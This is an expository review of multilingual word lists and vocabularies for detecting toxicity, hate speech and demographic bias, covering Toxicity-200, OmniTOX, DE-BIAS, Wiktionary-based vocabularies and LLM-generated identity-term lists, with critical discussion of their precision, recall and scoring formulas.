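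Corrections that take less work fix only part of the problem. Checking the flagged sentences by hand removes false alarms but doesn't improve recall. *No Language Left Behind* used the Bible as a baseline because it has much the same content in many languages. The researchers subtracted the share of text flagged in each language's Bible from the share flagged in other texts. This can remove false alarms from words such as "ass" for a donkey, provided they are about as common in the other texts. It can't correct for low recall, which reduces the measured rate by a factor rather than a fixed amount.

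Comparing two texts in the same language avoids much of the difficulty, because the same list, with the same gaps, is used for both. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) makes this kind of comparison. Its method adjusts a translation model during translation whenever a detector finds an offensive word in the unfinished output. Across 164 languages, it reduced added toxicity by 57%, as measured by ETOX.

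For most of those languages, ETOX both guided the method and scored it, so a model could improve its score just by avoiding the listed words. For six languages, the team also checked the results with a trained classifier. When ETOX guided the method, ETOX's count fell by 65.8% and the classifier's score by 58.9%, so most of the improvement seems real. The new translations are sometimes wrong. The original Spanish translation of "dreadlocked grandfathers" contained a vulgar word for breasts, and the method changed the phrase to *abuelos atrevidos*, "daring grandfathers".

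### HolisticBias in 164 languages

The largest test of the lists, in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, uses HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences. The sentences combine patterns, nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent." The descriptions cover 13 subjects, including race, gender, sexual orientation and body type. None of the English sentences contains a term on the English list, so a match in a translation is either added toxicity or a false alarm.

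The researchers translated the sentences into 164 languages and dropped the other 36 for three reasons:

| Reason | Languages dropped | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software couldn't reliably separate the words | 27 | Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Thai |
| The output had unknown symbols or untranslated English, or was hard to align with the original | 7 | Hungarian, Japanese, Korean |
| The list had too many entries that are offensive only in some contexts | 2 | Igbo, Pangasinan |

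Hindi, unlike Thai, puts spaces between words, so the problem in Hindi is probably that the software treats some vowel signs as punctuation and splits words at them. Of the 27 languages in the first row, 22 are South Asian, so the study covers little of a region with well over a billion people.

Added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% of sentences, and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum is 5% partly because the researchers had removed languages above that level, judging their lists to be faulty. Six languages had more than 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin.

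These high rates may also reflect the lists. The researchers used software to trace each flagged word back to the English word it came from. In most languages, the source was usually the description of the person. In Yoruba and Luo, most flagged words came from the surrounding sentence pattern, and nearly always from "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." This could happen if a list includes a translation of "worst" that is also an insult in other contexts, and one such entry would be enough to put a language near the top of the ranking. No one checked these two languages by hand.

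The results by subject are more informative about bias, since each subject's figure comes from the same 164 lists. Listed words appeared in 1.5% of translations about sexual orientation, 0.7% of those about gender and sex, and 0.4% of those about ability. For example, the model translated "queer", which many people use for themselves, with a slur in Spanish and Catalan. The highest rate, 3.0%, was for invented words such as "blicket". These have no correct translation, and the model sometimes produces something offensive.

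### What native speakers found

For eight target languages, a native-speaking linguist read every flagged sentence. The last column of the table gives the results for a second set of translations, of formal text.

| Language | Sentences flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged in formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 19 of 23 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 2 of 2 |
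| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | none flagged |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 9 of 9 |
| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | none flagged |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | – | none flagged |

The researchers report false positives below 1% in five of the eight languages. This percentage is the share of flagged sentences that were flagged wrongly (100% minus precision), not the false-alarm rate in the formula above. The list for Traditional Chinese, one of the five languages, flagged nothing, so only the other four provide evidence of high precision.

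The errors were large enough to reverse the order of Persian and French. Persian had more flagged sentences before the check but fewer after it, with 765 against 897 for French.

Precision also depended heavily on the text. Across the eight languages, 94% of the flags on HolisticBias were correct, compared with 5 of 37 on formal text. HolisticBias repeats each description in hundreds of sentences, so one bad translation can produce many correct flags. Translations of "queer" alone account for about a quarter of the French total. In formal text, real added toxicity is rare, so most flags are harmless uses of a listed word.

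The study also reports false negatives below 3% in every language, with French highest at 2.9%. The linguists read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and counted a miss only if the sentence contained another form of a word already on the list. Their instructions were to ignore any other word they found offensive. The result shows that translators had listed most forms of the words they chose, but not how many offensive words they left out, so it doesn't imply a recall of over 97%.

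### Short lists in TextDetox

Other collections also draw on Toxicity-200. The organisers of TextDetox, the project behind the competition on rewriting toxic text mentioned in the last section, merged openly available lists. Their Hindi list comes entirely from Toxicity-200, and their Amharic and German lists come partly from it. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* reports that the Tatar list, with 15,629 entries, is the longest after the Russian one.

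Dementieva and colleagues tested a program that simply deletes the listed words from toxic sentences. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by multiplying three measures: how harmless a classifier rates the new sentence, how well it keeps the original meaning, and how close it is to a human rewrite. The final column below shows how far deletion moved the score from that of the unchanged sentences towards that of the human rewrites.

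| Language | Entries | Unchanged | Listed words deleted | Human version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 245 | 0.217 | 0.270 | 0.601 | 14% |
| German | 247 | 0.287 | 0.362 | 0.733 | 17% |
| Hindi | 133 | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.298 | 27% |
| Russian | 140,517 | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.732 | 30% |
| Spanish | 1,200 | 0.090 | 0.319 | 0.709 | 37% |
| English | 3,390 | 0.061 | 0.447 | 0.711 | 59% |
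| Chinese | 3,840 | 0.069 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 80% |

The three shortest lists, for German, Amharic and Hindi, closed the least of the gap. Missing words are a likely reason, because deletion should have worked well in these languages. People rewriting the sentences deleted the toxic phrase in 44% to 47% of cases, compared with 27% in English.

Making a list longer stops helping at some point. The Russian list is about 41 times as long as the English one but closed half as much of the gap, possibly because many of its entries are inflected forms or rare words. The Chinese result makes the list look better than it is. Dementieva and colleagues had used a keyword list to choose the Chinese sentences, so each contained a known toxic word, and even the human versions scored only 0.201.

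### From ETOX to OmniTOX

The MuTox study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, which compared ETOX with a trained classifier on transcribed speech, also gives ETOX's results for each language.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Polish | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Urdu | 0 | 0 |

The high recall in Finnish and Polish is misleading. To find enough toxic speech in 28 of the 30 languages, the team used ETOX itself to choose many of the clips. The Polish figures imply that the list flagged nearly two-thirds of the test clips, and a list that flags so much will catch most of the toxic ones. For English, the team chose clips with a classifier instead, so the recall of 0.31 is a better guide.

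The failure in Urdu is harder to dismiss, because ETOX found none of the 278 toxic clips while a version of MuTox working from transcripts found 92%. Urdu was also one of the 164 languages in the HolisticBias study, and given this failure, a low count for Urdu there would have meant very little.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also looked at which English and Spanish entries caused the errors. Mild insults lowered precision most. "Stupid" and "fool" in English and *tonto* (silly) in Spanish matched often, but the annotators frequently didn't consider the clip toxic. Slurs had high precision but accounted for few of the toxic clips. That precision is mildly encouraging for bias detection, where slurs are the entries that matter most.

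In March 2026 Meta released OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox that covers 1,600 languages. According to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a large model called OmniSONAR first turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. A small network then turns those numbers into a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Only the small network learns from labelled examples, which takes about five minutes once the sentence representations are ready. It can apply what it learns from an insult in Spanish to a language without labelled examples.

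The researchers trained it on about 60,000 sentences from the MuTox data, 39% of them English or Spanish. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| Classifier | Mean AUC over 30 languages | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
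| MuTox | 0.798 | 0.645–0.949 |
| OmniSONAR version trained only on English and Spanish | 0.821 | 0.623–0.974 |
| OmniTOX | 0.860 | 0.664–0.972 |

OmniTOX did better than MuTox in 28 of the 30 languages. About 90% of the overall improvement came from the better sentence representations. The middle row is the most relevant to languages without labelled data, because that version was trained without labelled examples in 28 of the 30 languages and still beat MuTox on average.

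These results are good evidence that a classifier is now the better detector in the 30 languages tested. They are much weaker evidence for the other 1,570, as Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge. The 30 include most of the world's biggest languages, and OmniSONAR's representations may be weaker for languages with little training text. Even among the tested languages, most had only 137 to 245 test sentences. In Bengali, under 3% of the original MuTox test clips were toxic, so a set of that size would contain only around five toxic sentences.

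OmniTOX's recall also varies by language. A sentence counts as toxic if its score is above a chosen cut-off, and the same cut-off can catch 60% of toxic sentences in one language and 20% in another. Alastruey and colleagues suggest setting a separate cut-off for each language, but this requires labelled sentences, which most of the 1,600 languages don't have.

Another option is to translate the text into English and run an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that, in 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and classifier beat the best direct classifier not trained on the same kind of data. The comparison favours translation because there were many combinations to pick from. The approach also depends on the translator keeping the insult intact, and the HolisticBias study shows that translation can add offensive words.

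Lists still do things that OmniTOX can't. Its score doesn't identify the offending word or the group it targets, or distinguish a slur from ordinary swearing. Lists can also help create the training data that classifiers need. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* had no pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences for six of its languages, including Tatar and Hebrew, so it created 600 by inserting listed words into ready-made sentences. Training on these pairs doesn't teach the model toxic words that are missing from the lists.

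## Vocabularies that explain each term: DE-BIAS and an English, French and Greek set

A match on a list like Toxicity-200 shows only that a text contains an offensive word. Two European vocabularies also explain what is wrong with each term. People who see a flagged term can read the explanation, and a language model can use it to decide whether the term is offensive in a particular sentence.

DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project that ran in 2023 and 2024, made its vocabulary for museums, archives and libraries. Their online catalogues often reproduce descriptions written decades ago. Many of these descriptions appear on Europeana, a website that combines records from more than 3,200 European institutions.

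### Why the old words stay in the catalogue

Masschelein, Truyen and colleagues (2023), in *Report on research into bias types and patterns*, argue against institutions simply deleting or replacing offending words, partly because the replacements go out of date too. "Handicap" gave way to "disability", and some organisations now prefer "impairment". Replacement can also be slow and political. In 2016 the Library of Congress decided to drop its subject heading "Illegal aliens", but the decision met opposition and the heading stayed until 2021.

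Several people from the affected communities also told the project that replacing or masking the words would remove true accounts of past discrimination and diminish the resilience of those who resisted it, according to Rose and Isaac in *The DE-BIAS Vocabulary and Knowledge Graph*. Europeana therefore leaves the original description unchanged, highlights the term and shows the explanation beside it. The tool flags a term regardless of the cataloguer's intent, which is rarely possible to find out.

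The project also considered adding its suggested alternatives to the records, so that a search for "Inuit" would find a photograph whose description uses only "Eskimo". It didn't do this, because whether a term is offensive and which alternative is right both depend on the context.

### Glossaries and community workshops

The editors consulted more than 100 glossaries and academic publications, according to the project's English edition, DE-BIAS (2024). *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of more than 170 sources of all kinds. One of the most important was *Words Matter*, a 2018 glossary from the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures. The editors also searched Europeana to see whether candidate terms occurred in real records.

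The project then held 12 workshops with more than 60 members of affected communities and their allies. Participants searched catalogues for offensive terms and discussed existing descriptions, then revised draft entries in follow-up meetings. Each language had its own theme.

| Language | Terms | Theme of the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| English | 220 | Gender and sexual identity |
| German | 163 | Ethnicity and religion, especially antisemitism |
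| Dutch | 161 | Migration and colonial history |
| French | 75 | Migration and colonial history |
| Italian | 68 | Gender and sexual identity |

The 687 terms cover all three themes and some other subjects, such as disability. Because the project wanted more than 600 terms, the workshops could discuss only some of them in depth, and no community reviewed the themes left out of the workshops in its language. Many entries therefore depend on published glossaries and the editors' judgement. More workshops would have added to the project's costs, since individual participants in Belgium and the Netherlands received €200 to €300 and one six-month liaison role cost €4,320.

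Rose and Isaac say the lists differ in length because some countries have produced more research and glossaries on discrimination than others, and because the choice of workshop theme affected which terms the editors collected. The French list has fewer than half as many terms as the Dutch one, although the workshops in both languages covered the same theme.

Even the English total depends on how one counts. Rose and Isaac give 220 terms for December 2024, while the figure in the English edition of the same month is nearly 250. That edition has only 171 entries, because an entry can cover several words. The entry for "ape", for example, covers nine names for apes and monkeys, all acceptable when they refer to animals.

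Separate teams wrote the DE-BIAS list for each language, rather than translating one list as HurtLex did. This let them treat the same word differently. "Queer" is on the English list because it was an insult before the community reclaimed it, but it isn't on the Italian list because Italian borrowed the word recently and only in its positive sense.

### The entry for "discover"

The English entry for "discover" shows what editors recorded for each term. The table paraphrases its text.

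| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Terms | Discover, discovery |
| Explanation | The words are neutral when they refer to finding information or learning how something works. The "discovery" of a country is a problem because it implies that the place did not exist, was unknown to Europeans or had no inhabitants before they arrived. This erases the societies already living there, and suggests that art and culture began with, for example, Columbus. |
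| Recommendation | Use with caution. A phrase such as "was the first European to reach" would be more appropriate. |
| Source | *Words Matter*, page 103 |

The editors aimed for language that a lower secondary pupil could read. The machine-readable version also lists the kinds of bias involved and marks terms that have harmless uses, about a quarter of the vocabulary. The explanation for "discover" gives a language model enough information to distinguish "the discovery of penicillin" from "Columbus's discovery of America".

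An ordinary dictionary would not label "discover" as derogatory. It works more like an association term, but is paired with the name of a place instead of a group. "Explore" and "adventure" are on the list for similar reasons, while "exotic" is acceptable for plants and animals but not for people. "Karen" and "snowflake" are absent, but catalogue descriptions would rarely contain them as insults.

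Some entries are only for cataloguers to read. They include "bachelor" (once a euphemism for a gay man), "exchange" (which can make colonial rule sound like a fair trade) and "frog" (a rude name for a French person). The tool ignores these words because catalogue records often had too little context to show which meaning applied, and false alarms were frequent.

### How the tool finds the terms

Catalogue text needs some steps that social media posts do not. German and Dutch form compound words freely, so the program first splits them into their parts. It then reduces every word to its lemma. The standard lemmatizer got some old-fashioned terms wrong, so the developers added 162 rules to correct them. The program then accepts only exact matches, since cataloguers don't disguise their spelling to get past a filter.

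A second program looks for the names of people, places and organisations, and the tool discards any match inside a name. This prevents it from flagging the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf". But the same rule could make the tool miss terms on its list. "Bombay" is on the English list as a colonial name for Mumbai, and a filter that discards all place names would always discard it.

If a term has harmless uses, a language model reads the term's explanation and the record, then classifies the use as contentious or not. The developers tried letting the model reason before answering, but this was too slow for millions of records.

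By 2025 the tool had processed more than 7.9 million Europeana records and produced over 77,000 annotations, about one for every hundred records. Museums can also run it on their own data through MINT, a service for preparing records for publication, and decide what to do with the results.

### Eight validation campaigns

To test the tool, the project needed records in which people had already judged the terms, but no suitable collection existed. The team searched five million Europeana records for the terms, using lemma matching. For terms that did not occur there, it took texts from Wikipedia, dictionaries and other sites, and in a few cases generated them with ChatGPT.

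In eight online campaigns, 145 heritage professionals, subject experts and members of affected communities then voted on whether the flags were right. They cast more than 10,000 votes on more than 3,000 flags, about three per flag. If the votes for and against differed by less than two, the organisers decided. The resulting collection has about 3,700 texts and covers every term.

| Version of the tool | Precision | Characters per second |
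|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 0.70 | 15,112 |
| With the name filter | 0.71 | 15,092 |
| With the language model | 0.86 | 787 |
| With both | 0.87 | 813 |

The language model removed more than half of the false alarms but made the tool about 19 times slower. At these speeds, processing the text of the five million records (some 690 million characters) would take 13 hours with matching only and nearly ten days with both additions. The name filter had little effect on precision, but the test texts contained few names, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues expect it to matter more for catalogue fields such as "creator".

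These figures come from Mixtral 8x7B, one of seven language models the team tried. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had a slightly higher overall precision of 0.88. Its precision was 0.97 in French and Italian, 0.88 in German, 0.83 in English and 0.76 in Dutch. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues attribute the high French and Italian scores to those lists having few ambiguous terms. The Dutch list has many, and the models were also weaker in Dutch. The least successful model, EuroLLM-9B, had a precision of 0.42 in Dutch and 0.73 overall, hardly better than using no language model.

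High precision is easier to achieve with a short list of unambiguous words, so these scores don't show that the French and Italian lists are better than the others. The team could not measure recall because it had selected texts that contained a listed term. It had also balanced the collection so that common terms did not dominate. In a real catalogue, a frequent word such as "race" or "discovery" could affect precision much more. If precision were also 0.87 on Europeana, about 10,000 of the 77,000 annotations would be wrong.

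Workshop participants pointed out that catalogue descriptions often omit facts, such as a same-sex relationship, or lack the correct names for a community's customs. No vocabulary can solve this problem, because the tool can flag only words that are in the record.

### From Wiktionary labels to entries

Two developers of the DE-BIAS tool, Jason Liartis and Orfeas Menis Mastromichalakis, also worked on the English, French and Greek vocabularies described in *Explain the Flag*. These are for finding hate speech in online posts, and the terms come from Wiktionary, a free dictionary that anyone can edit. Its editors label words as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. Liartis and colleagues chose it mainly because they found no other open source that was large enough, especially for Greek. They built the vocabularies in five steps:

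1. A program downloaded the words with relevant labels, such as "English derogatory terms" or *Insultes en français*, and extracted their definitions.
2. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went through the English and French words and removed those that do not demean a group. Native speakers did this by hand for Greek.
3. Claude assigned each remaining English and French word to one or more categories, such as gender, race or religion. People again did this for Greek.
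4. In all three languages, Claude combined the Wiktionary definitions of each word into one description that covers both its harmless and its offensive meanings, and explains when and why it offends.
5. Two legal experts who work on hate speech checked the results and corrected them where necessary.

| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Wiktionary | 11,310 | 3,749 | 965 |
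| Final entries | 3,904 | 1,644 | 288 |
| Share kept | 35% | 44% | 30% |
| Entries that the experts reviewed | 10% | 10% | All |

The second step removes general insults and swearing, which make up much of HurtLex and Toxicity-200. The instructions to Claude give "nerd" as an example of a word to reject, because it mocks a person without demeaning an identity group. An example of a term to keep is "welfare queen", because it relies on stereotypes about poor people and Black women. A match on the finished list is therefore better evidence of bias than a match on a list of profanity.

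The experts were satisfied with more than 90% of the results they checked, and most of the others needed only small corrections. If the English and French samples were representative, up to about 390 English and 160 French entries may still need correction. Readers can notice a bad description, but a word that Claude wrongly rejected is harder to notice because it has no entry.

English has nearly 14 times as many entries as Greek, and the gap is even wider for some kinds of bias. An entry can belong to more than one category.

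| Category | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1,109 | 410 | 61 |
| Ethnicity | 1,194 | 449 | 45 |
| Race | 842 | 189 | 12 |
| Religion | 400 | 177 | 10 |
| Sexual orientation | 455 | 102 | 47 |

The English list has 70 times as many race terms as the Greek list but only about ten times as many terms about sexual orientation. Part of the difference arises because Claude gave English entries an average of 1.5 categories each, while the people who sorted the Greek words gave them 1.2. Even so, counting matches by category would make Greek posts look much less racist than English ones, relative to the amount of homophobia in each.

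### Two routes to a decision

The system examines each text in two ways. In the first, it matches lemmas in the text to vocabulary entries, and a language model checks each match against the entry's description. For example, the Greek word for "sister" can also mean a nun or be an insult for a gay man, and the description covers all three meanings.

An early version of the instructions led the model to flag almost every occurrence of a listed term. Liartis and colleagues then told it to first identify the term's meaning, then consider both the hateful and the neutral reading, decide, and explain its decision in under 100 words. They told it to assume a harmless meaning if the meaning was very hard to determine. After it flagged several news headlines, they also told it not to flag quotations. These steps take longer than the yes-or-no answer in DE-BIAS.

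The other route uses a language model instead of a list to classify whether a text attacks anyone because of who they are. The model is given the text, a definition of hate speech and the identity characteristics it covers. This route can detect a hostile sentence made up of ordinary words. The system flags a text if either route does, so adding the vocabulary to the model can raise recall but never lower it. When both routes flag a text, the model merges the two explanations.

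### Where the vocabulary helped most

Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 tweets, 600 each in English and Greek and 400 in French. Eighteen volunteers who worked with organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights labelled the tweets, with three annotators for each tweet. The team compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with two small models of 8 billion parameters each, one for English and French and one adapted to Greek. "Alone" in the table means the route without a list.

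| Language and model | Precision, alone → with vocabulary | Recall, alone → with vocabulary | F1, alone → with vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| English, small model | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| French, small model | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
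| Greek, small model | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

The vocabulary helped most in French with the small model, which had missed nearly half of the hateful tweets on its own. The same model did much better in English, where the vocabulary made no difference to F1. One reason is that the small model judged the English terms in context less accurately than Claude. Its precision on the vocabulary route was 0.81, compared with Claude's 0.94, so the extra correct flags came with more false alarms.

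Greek has the fewest resources of the three languages, but it did not gain the most. With Claude judging the matches, however, its 288 entries found 30% of the hateful tweets, about the same share as the 3,904 English entries (29%). The tweets came from different collections, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a few common insults account for most matches and that thousands of rarer entries add little recall on a test of this size. Liartis and colleagues argue that the rare entries matter more for new or unusual insults, which such tests seldom contain.

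The comparison probably overstates what the vocabulary adds, because the instructions also differed. The model working alone was told not to count a slur as hate speech unless it was directed at a person or group. The model judging vocabulary terms had no such restriction, and the team's own definition covers slurs that are not aimed at a member of the group. The team reports, without giving scores, that telling the model working alone to look for derogatory terms helped slightly but did not match the combined system.

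The gain also depends on how disputed tweets are counted. The annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the table uses the answer they leaned towards. They gave both "yes" and "no" answers for 29% of the tweets in English, compared with 10% in French. If only tweets that all three annotators called hateful count as hate speech, the vocabulary slightly lowers F1 in English and Greek for both models. In French it still raises the small model's F1, from 0.65 to 0.76. Many of the extra English and Greek flags must therefore be on tweets people disagree about.

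The annotators also rated the content of Claude's explanations on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.24 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek. When they marked an explanation down, it was most often for irrelevant information or wordiness. The Greek score is low partly because precision was lower in Greek, and a model that wrongly flags a tweet also has to invent a reason.

### Communities or Wiktionary as a source

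The French list from Wiktionary has 22 times as many entries as DE-BIAS has French terms, and the English list has 18 times as many as DE-BIAS has English terms. The larger lists are not necessarily better, because the vocabularies are for different kinds of text. DE-BIAS would miss most of the insults in a collection of tweets, but it includes "discover", which a list of insults would miss in a museum catalogue.

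In the workshops, affected people explained why a word hurts and what they would prefer, which a dictionary label can't do. Their explanations give a museum a better answer to a visitor who objects to a flag, or to the absence of one. For some reclaimed words, the DE-BIAS entries recommend using them only for people who use the word for themselves. Liartis and colleagues found that Wiktionary did not always reflect recent reclamation, so some of Claude's descriptions treated friendly uses as derogatory until someone corrected them. But 60 workshop participants can't speak for every community in five languages, and a workshop in one city may not represent the people who use a word elsewhere.

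Volunteers revise Wiktionary continually, and researchers have used its definitions to find words whose meanings have changed. However, the amount of revision depends on the number of editors, and the Greek edition yielded less than a tenth as many candidates as the English one. A language with few editors may have good definitions of common insults but none of recent ones. The published vocabularies are copies from a particular date, so they will not include later edits unless someone repeats the five steps, and people would again need to check every entry in the Greek version.

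The DE-BIAS project intended its vocabulary to keep changing after the project ended. Rose and Welter's *Editorial Guidelines for the DE-BIAS Vocabulary* is for community members, heritage professionals and researchers who want to contribute. The EU's Publications Office hosts the vocabulary and accepts proposals for new concepts and corrections in any of the 24 official EU languages, under the procedure in its *How to contribute*. Its *Thesauri* page still lists only the original five languages. Proposing a word takes a few minutes, but someone still has to research its history, write the explanation and, ideally, pay the people it concerns to discuss it.

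## Lists generated by a language model for gender, religion and age

Liartis and colleagues used Claude to sort and describe words that people had entered in Wiktionary. In December 2025, Görge and colleagues had a language model generate the words. Their lists contain identity terms instead of insults, because they wanted to measure how often a collection of training text mentions each group. The lists are in English and cover two genders, three age groups and five religions.

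### Six criteria for an identity term

Görge and colleagues first set out what a word must do to qualify for a list.

| A word must | A word that fails |
|---|---|
| Name a group or one of its members | "bull" and "cow", which an earlier list included as gendered words |
| Be correct, for example in spelling | "mentleman" |
| Belong to only one group within the attribute | "monk" for Buddhists, since Christians have monks too |
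| Be free of associations | "European" for Christians, "learner" for the young |
| Be simple | "male developer", because "male" would already match |
| Not be a personal name | "Markus", which has Christian associations but doesn't show that someone is a Christian |

The third criterion concerns only confusion between groups. "Monk" fails it for Buddhism but is on the gender list, paired with "nun". Words that also have a meaning unrelated to people can still pass. "Cardinal" is on the list for Christianity because none of the other four religions has cardinals, but it will also match the bird. "Middle", on the list for middle-aged people, will match "the middle of the road".

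### From 15 runs to a reviewed list

Görge and colleagues build each list in three steps:

1. A language model receives the criteria as rules, with examples of good and bad words, and generates 300 words. It does this 15 times. A program merges the results and removes duplicates, and further prompts ask for missing counterparts and plurals, such as "groom" and "brides" for "bride".
2. The program counts each word in a collection of text and deletes any that never occur.
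3. A person checks the highest-ranked words against the criteria.

For gender, they counted words in Small Heap, a collection of about 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. They took the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words, which made 324 different pairs, and the reviewer kept 142 of them. For religion and age, ranking by frequency put vague words such as "community" above "protestant", so they took the first 100 words per group in the order the model generated them.

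The final lists have 142 entries each for women and men. The religion lists have 75 entries for Islam, 53 for Christianity, 38 for Judaism, 33 for Hinduism and 18 for Buddhism. The age lists have 83 entries for young people, 81 for old people and only 19 for middle-aged people, because words such as "parent" fit several ages.

To see how much a model would miss, Görge and colleagues compared the gender lists with a widely used list from 2018. They first checked its 222 pairs against their own criteria and kept 171.

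| | Female words | Share of reference list covered | Male words | Share of reference list covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 589 | 53% | 426 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,154 | 80% | 1,358 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 after review | 142 | 56% | 142 | 56% |

GPT-4.1 had higher coverage partly because it repeated itself less and so produced two to three times as many different words. The drop to 56% after review is less serious than it looks, because the reference words missing from the final list, such as "czarina" and "enchantress", are rarer in Small Heap than the new words GPT-4.1 added.

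The review matters more than the choice of model. The reviewer rejected 56% of the gender pairs even though the model's instructions included the criteria, partly because of flaws in those instructions. They listed "Laura" as a valid label and then as a name to avoid, and they gave "monk" as a good word for Buddhists.

A single member of the team reviewed every list, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The printed lists suggest that a second reviewer would have helped. The reviewer removed "respected" from the list for old people as an association but kept "venerable", "wrinkled" and the derogatory terms "geezer" and "crone". The paper gives "Chaturvedi" as an example of a surname removed from the Hindu list, but the printed list still includes it, along with "Trivedi" and "Dwivedi". "Cohen" is on the Jewish list, so an article about anyone with that surname adds to the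 count for Judaism. Even "mentleman" remained on the reference list after the check. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that more advice from linguists would improve the lists.

### The Demographic Representation score

To turn matches into one figure, Görge and colleagues use the Demographic Representation score from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, a benchmark that applied it to text written by language models. For M groups:

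score = ½ × sum over the groups of |group's share of all matches − 1/M|

Suppose a text has 300 matches for women and 700 for men. The shares are 0.3 and 0.7, each 0.2 away from an even split, so the score is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This means a fifth of the 1,000 matches would have to switch from men to women to make the numbers equal.

The score is 0 when all groups have equally many matches and highest when one group has them all. That group is then 1 − 1/M above its even share, and each of the other M − 1 groups is 1/M below:

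maximum = ½ × [(1 − 1/M) + (M − 1) × 1/M] = 1 − 1/M

Görge and colleagues give the maximum score as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups; HELM gives the right formula. For five religions, 1/M would be 0.2, but they report a score of 0.409.

The maximum score rises with the number of groups, so scores for different attributes aren't directly comparable. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) solves this by dividing a score of the same kind by its maximum. The last column below gives the result of this division for Small Heap.

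| Attribute | Groups | Score | Maximum | Score divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Age | 3 | 0.355 | 0.667 | 0.53 |
| Religion | 5 | 0.409 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

Religion has the highest raw score, but age is the least balanced once the maximum is taken into account.

To test whether the score responds to a known change, Görge and colleagues also calculated it for a version of Small Heap in which other researchers had replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones and "he" and "she" with singular "they". The score fell from 0.216 to 0.145, as men's share of the matches fell from 71.6% to 64.5%. The score worked as intended here, but it depends only on shares, so it would not have changed if the replacements had removed half the male words and half the female words. It also doesn't show which group has more matches, so readers need the counts as well.

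What is counted can matter as much as the formula. The score counts every occurrence, so one long biography can contribute hundreds of matches for "he". *ROBBIE* (2023), an earlier keyword audit of training text, instead counts the documents that contain a term. In *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), a collection of conversations contained more distinct implicitly masculine words than implicitly feminine ones (52 versus 27), but the feminine words occurred more often (10,724 times versus 1,696).

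### How long a list needs to be

Görge and colleagues calculated the gender score with only the most frequent word from each list, then with the two most frequent, and so on. Once each list had about 30 words, adding another changed the score by less than 0.00001. The scores for age and religion levelled off similarly. A few common words, such as "he" and "she", supply most of the matches, so rarer words such as "laird" or "prioress" barely change the score.

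A score that has levelled off may still be wrong. If a common entry such as "middle" mostly matches irrelevant text, adding rarer words won't correct the total. The test also can't detect the effect of words that the criteria exclude. Personal names, for example, are very common in news, and counting them could change the balance between men and women.

Finding individual stereotypes requires longer lists, because a search can miss every sentence that mentions the group only by a word not on the list. For example, a list of the 30 most frequent female words might well leave out "waitress", and a stereotype about waitresses would then never reach the language model that checks for stereotypes.

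The full lists for gender, age and religion matched 555,767 sentences in Small Heap. A language model classified 36,681 (6.6%) as stereotypes, and a second check of how strongly each was worded left 15,645 (2.8%). Some of those were false alarms, such as "he's a muslim somali immigrant". Together, the two checks were 79.9% accurate on 134 human-labelled sentences. Only 31 of those sentences contained a stereotype, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 76.9% accurate. F1, averaged over stereotypes and other sentences, was more encouraging, at 0.72.

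### Whether to divide by list length

A longer list has more chances to match, so one could divide each group's count by the number of words on its list. Görge and colleagues report that HELM does this to make lists of different sizes comparable, and they explain why they don't do it themselves. HELM's published formula only adds up the counts, so any division must happen in its code.

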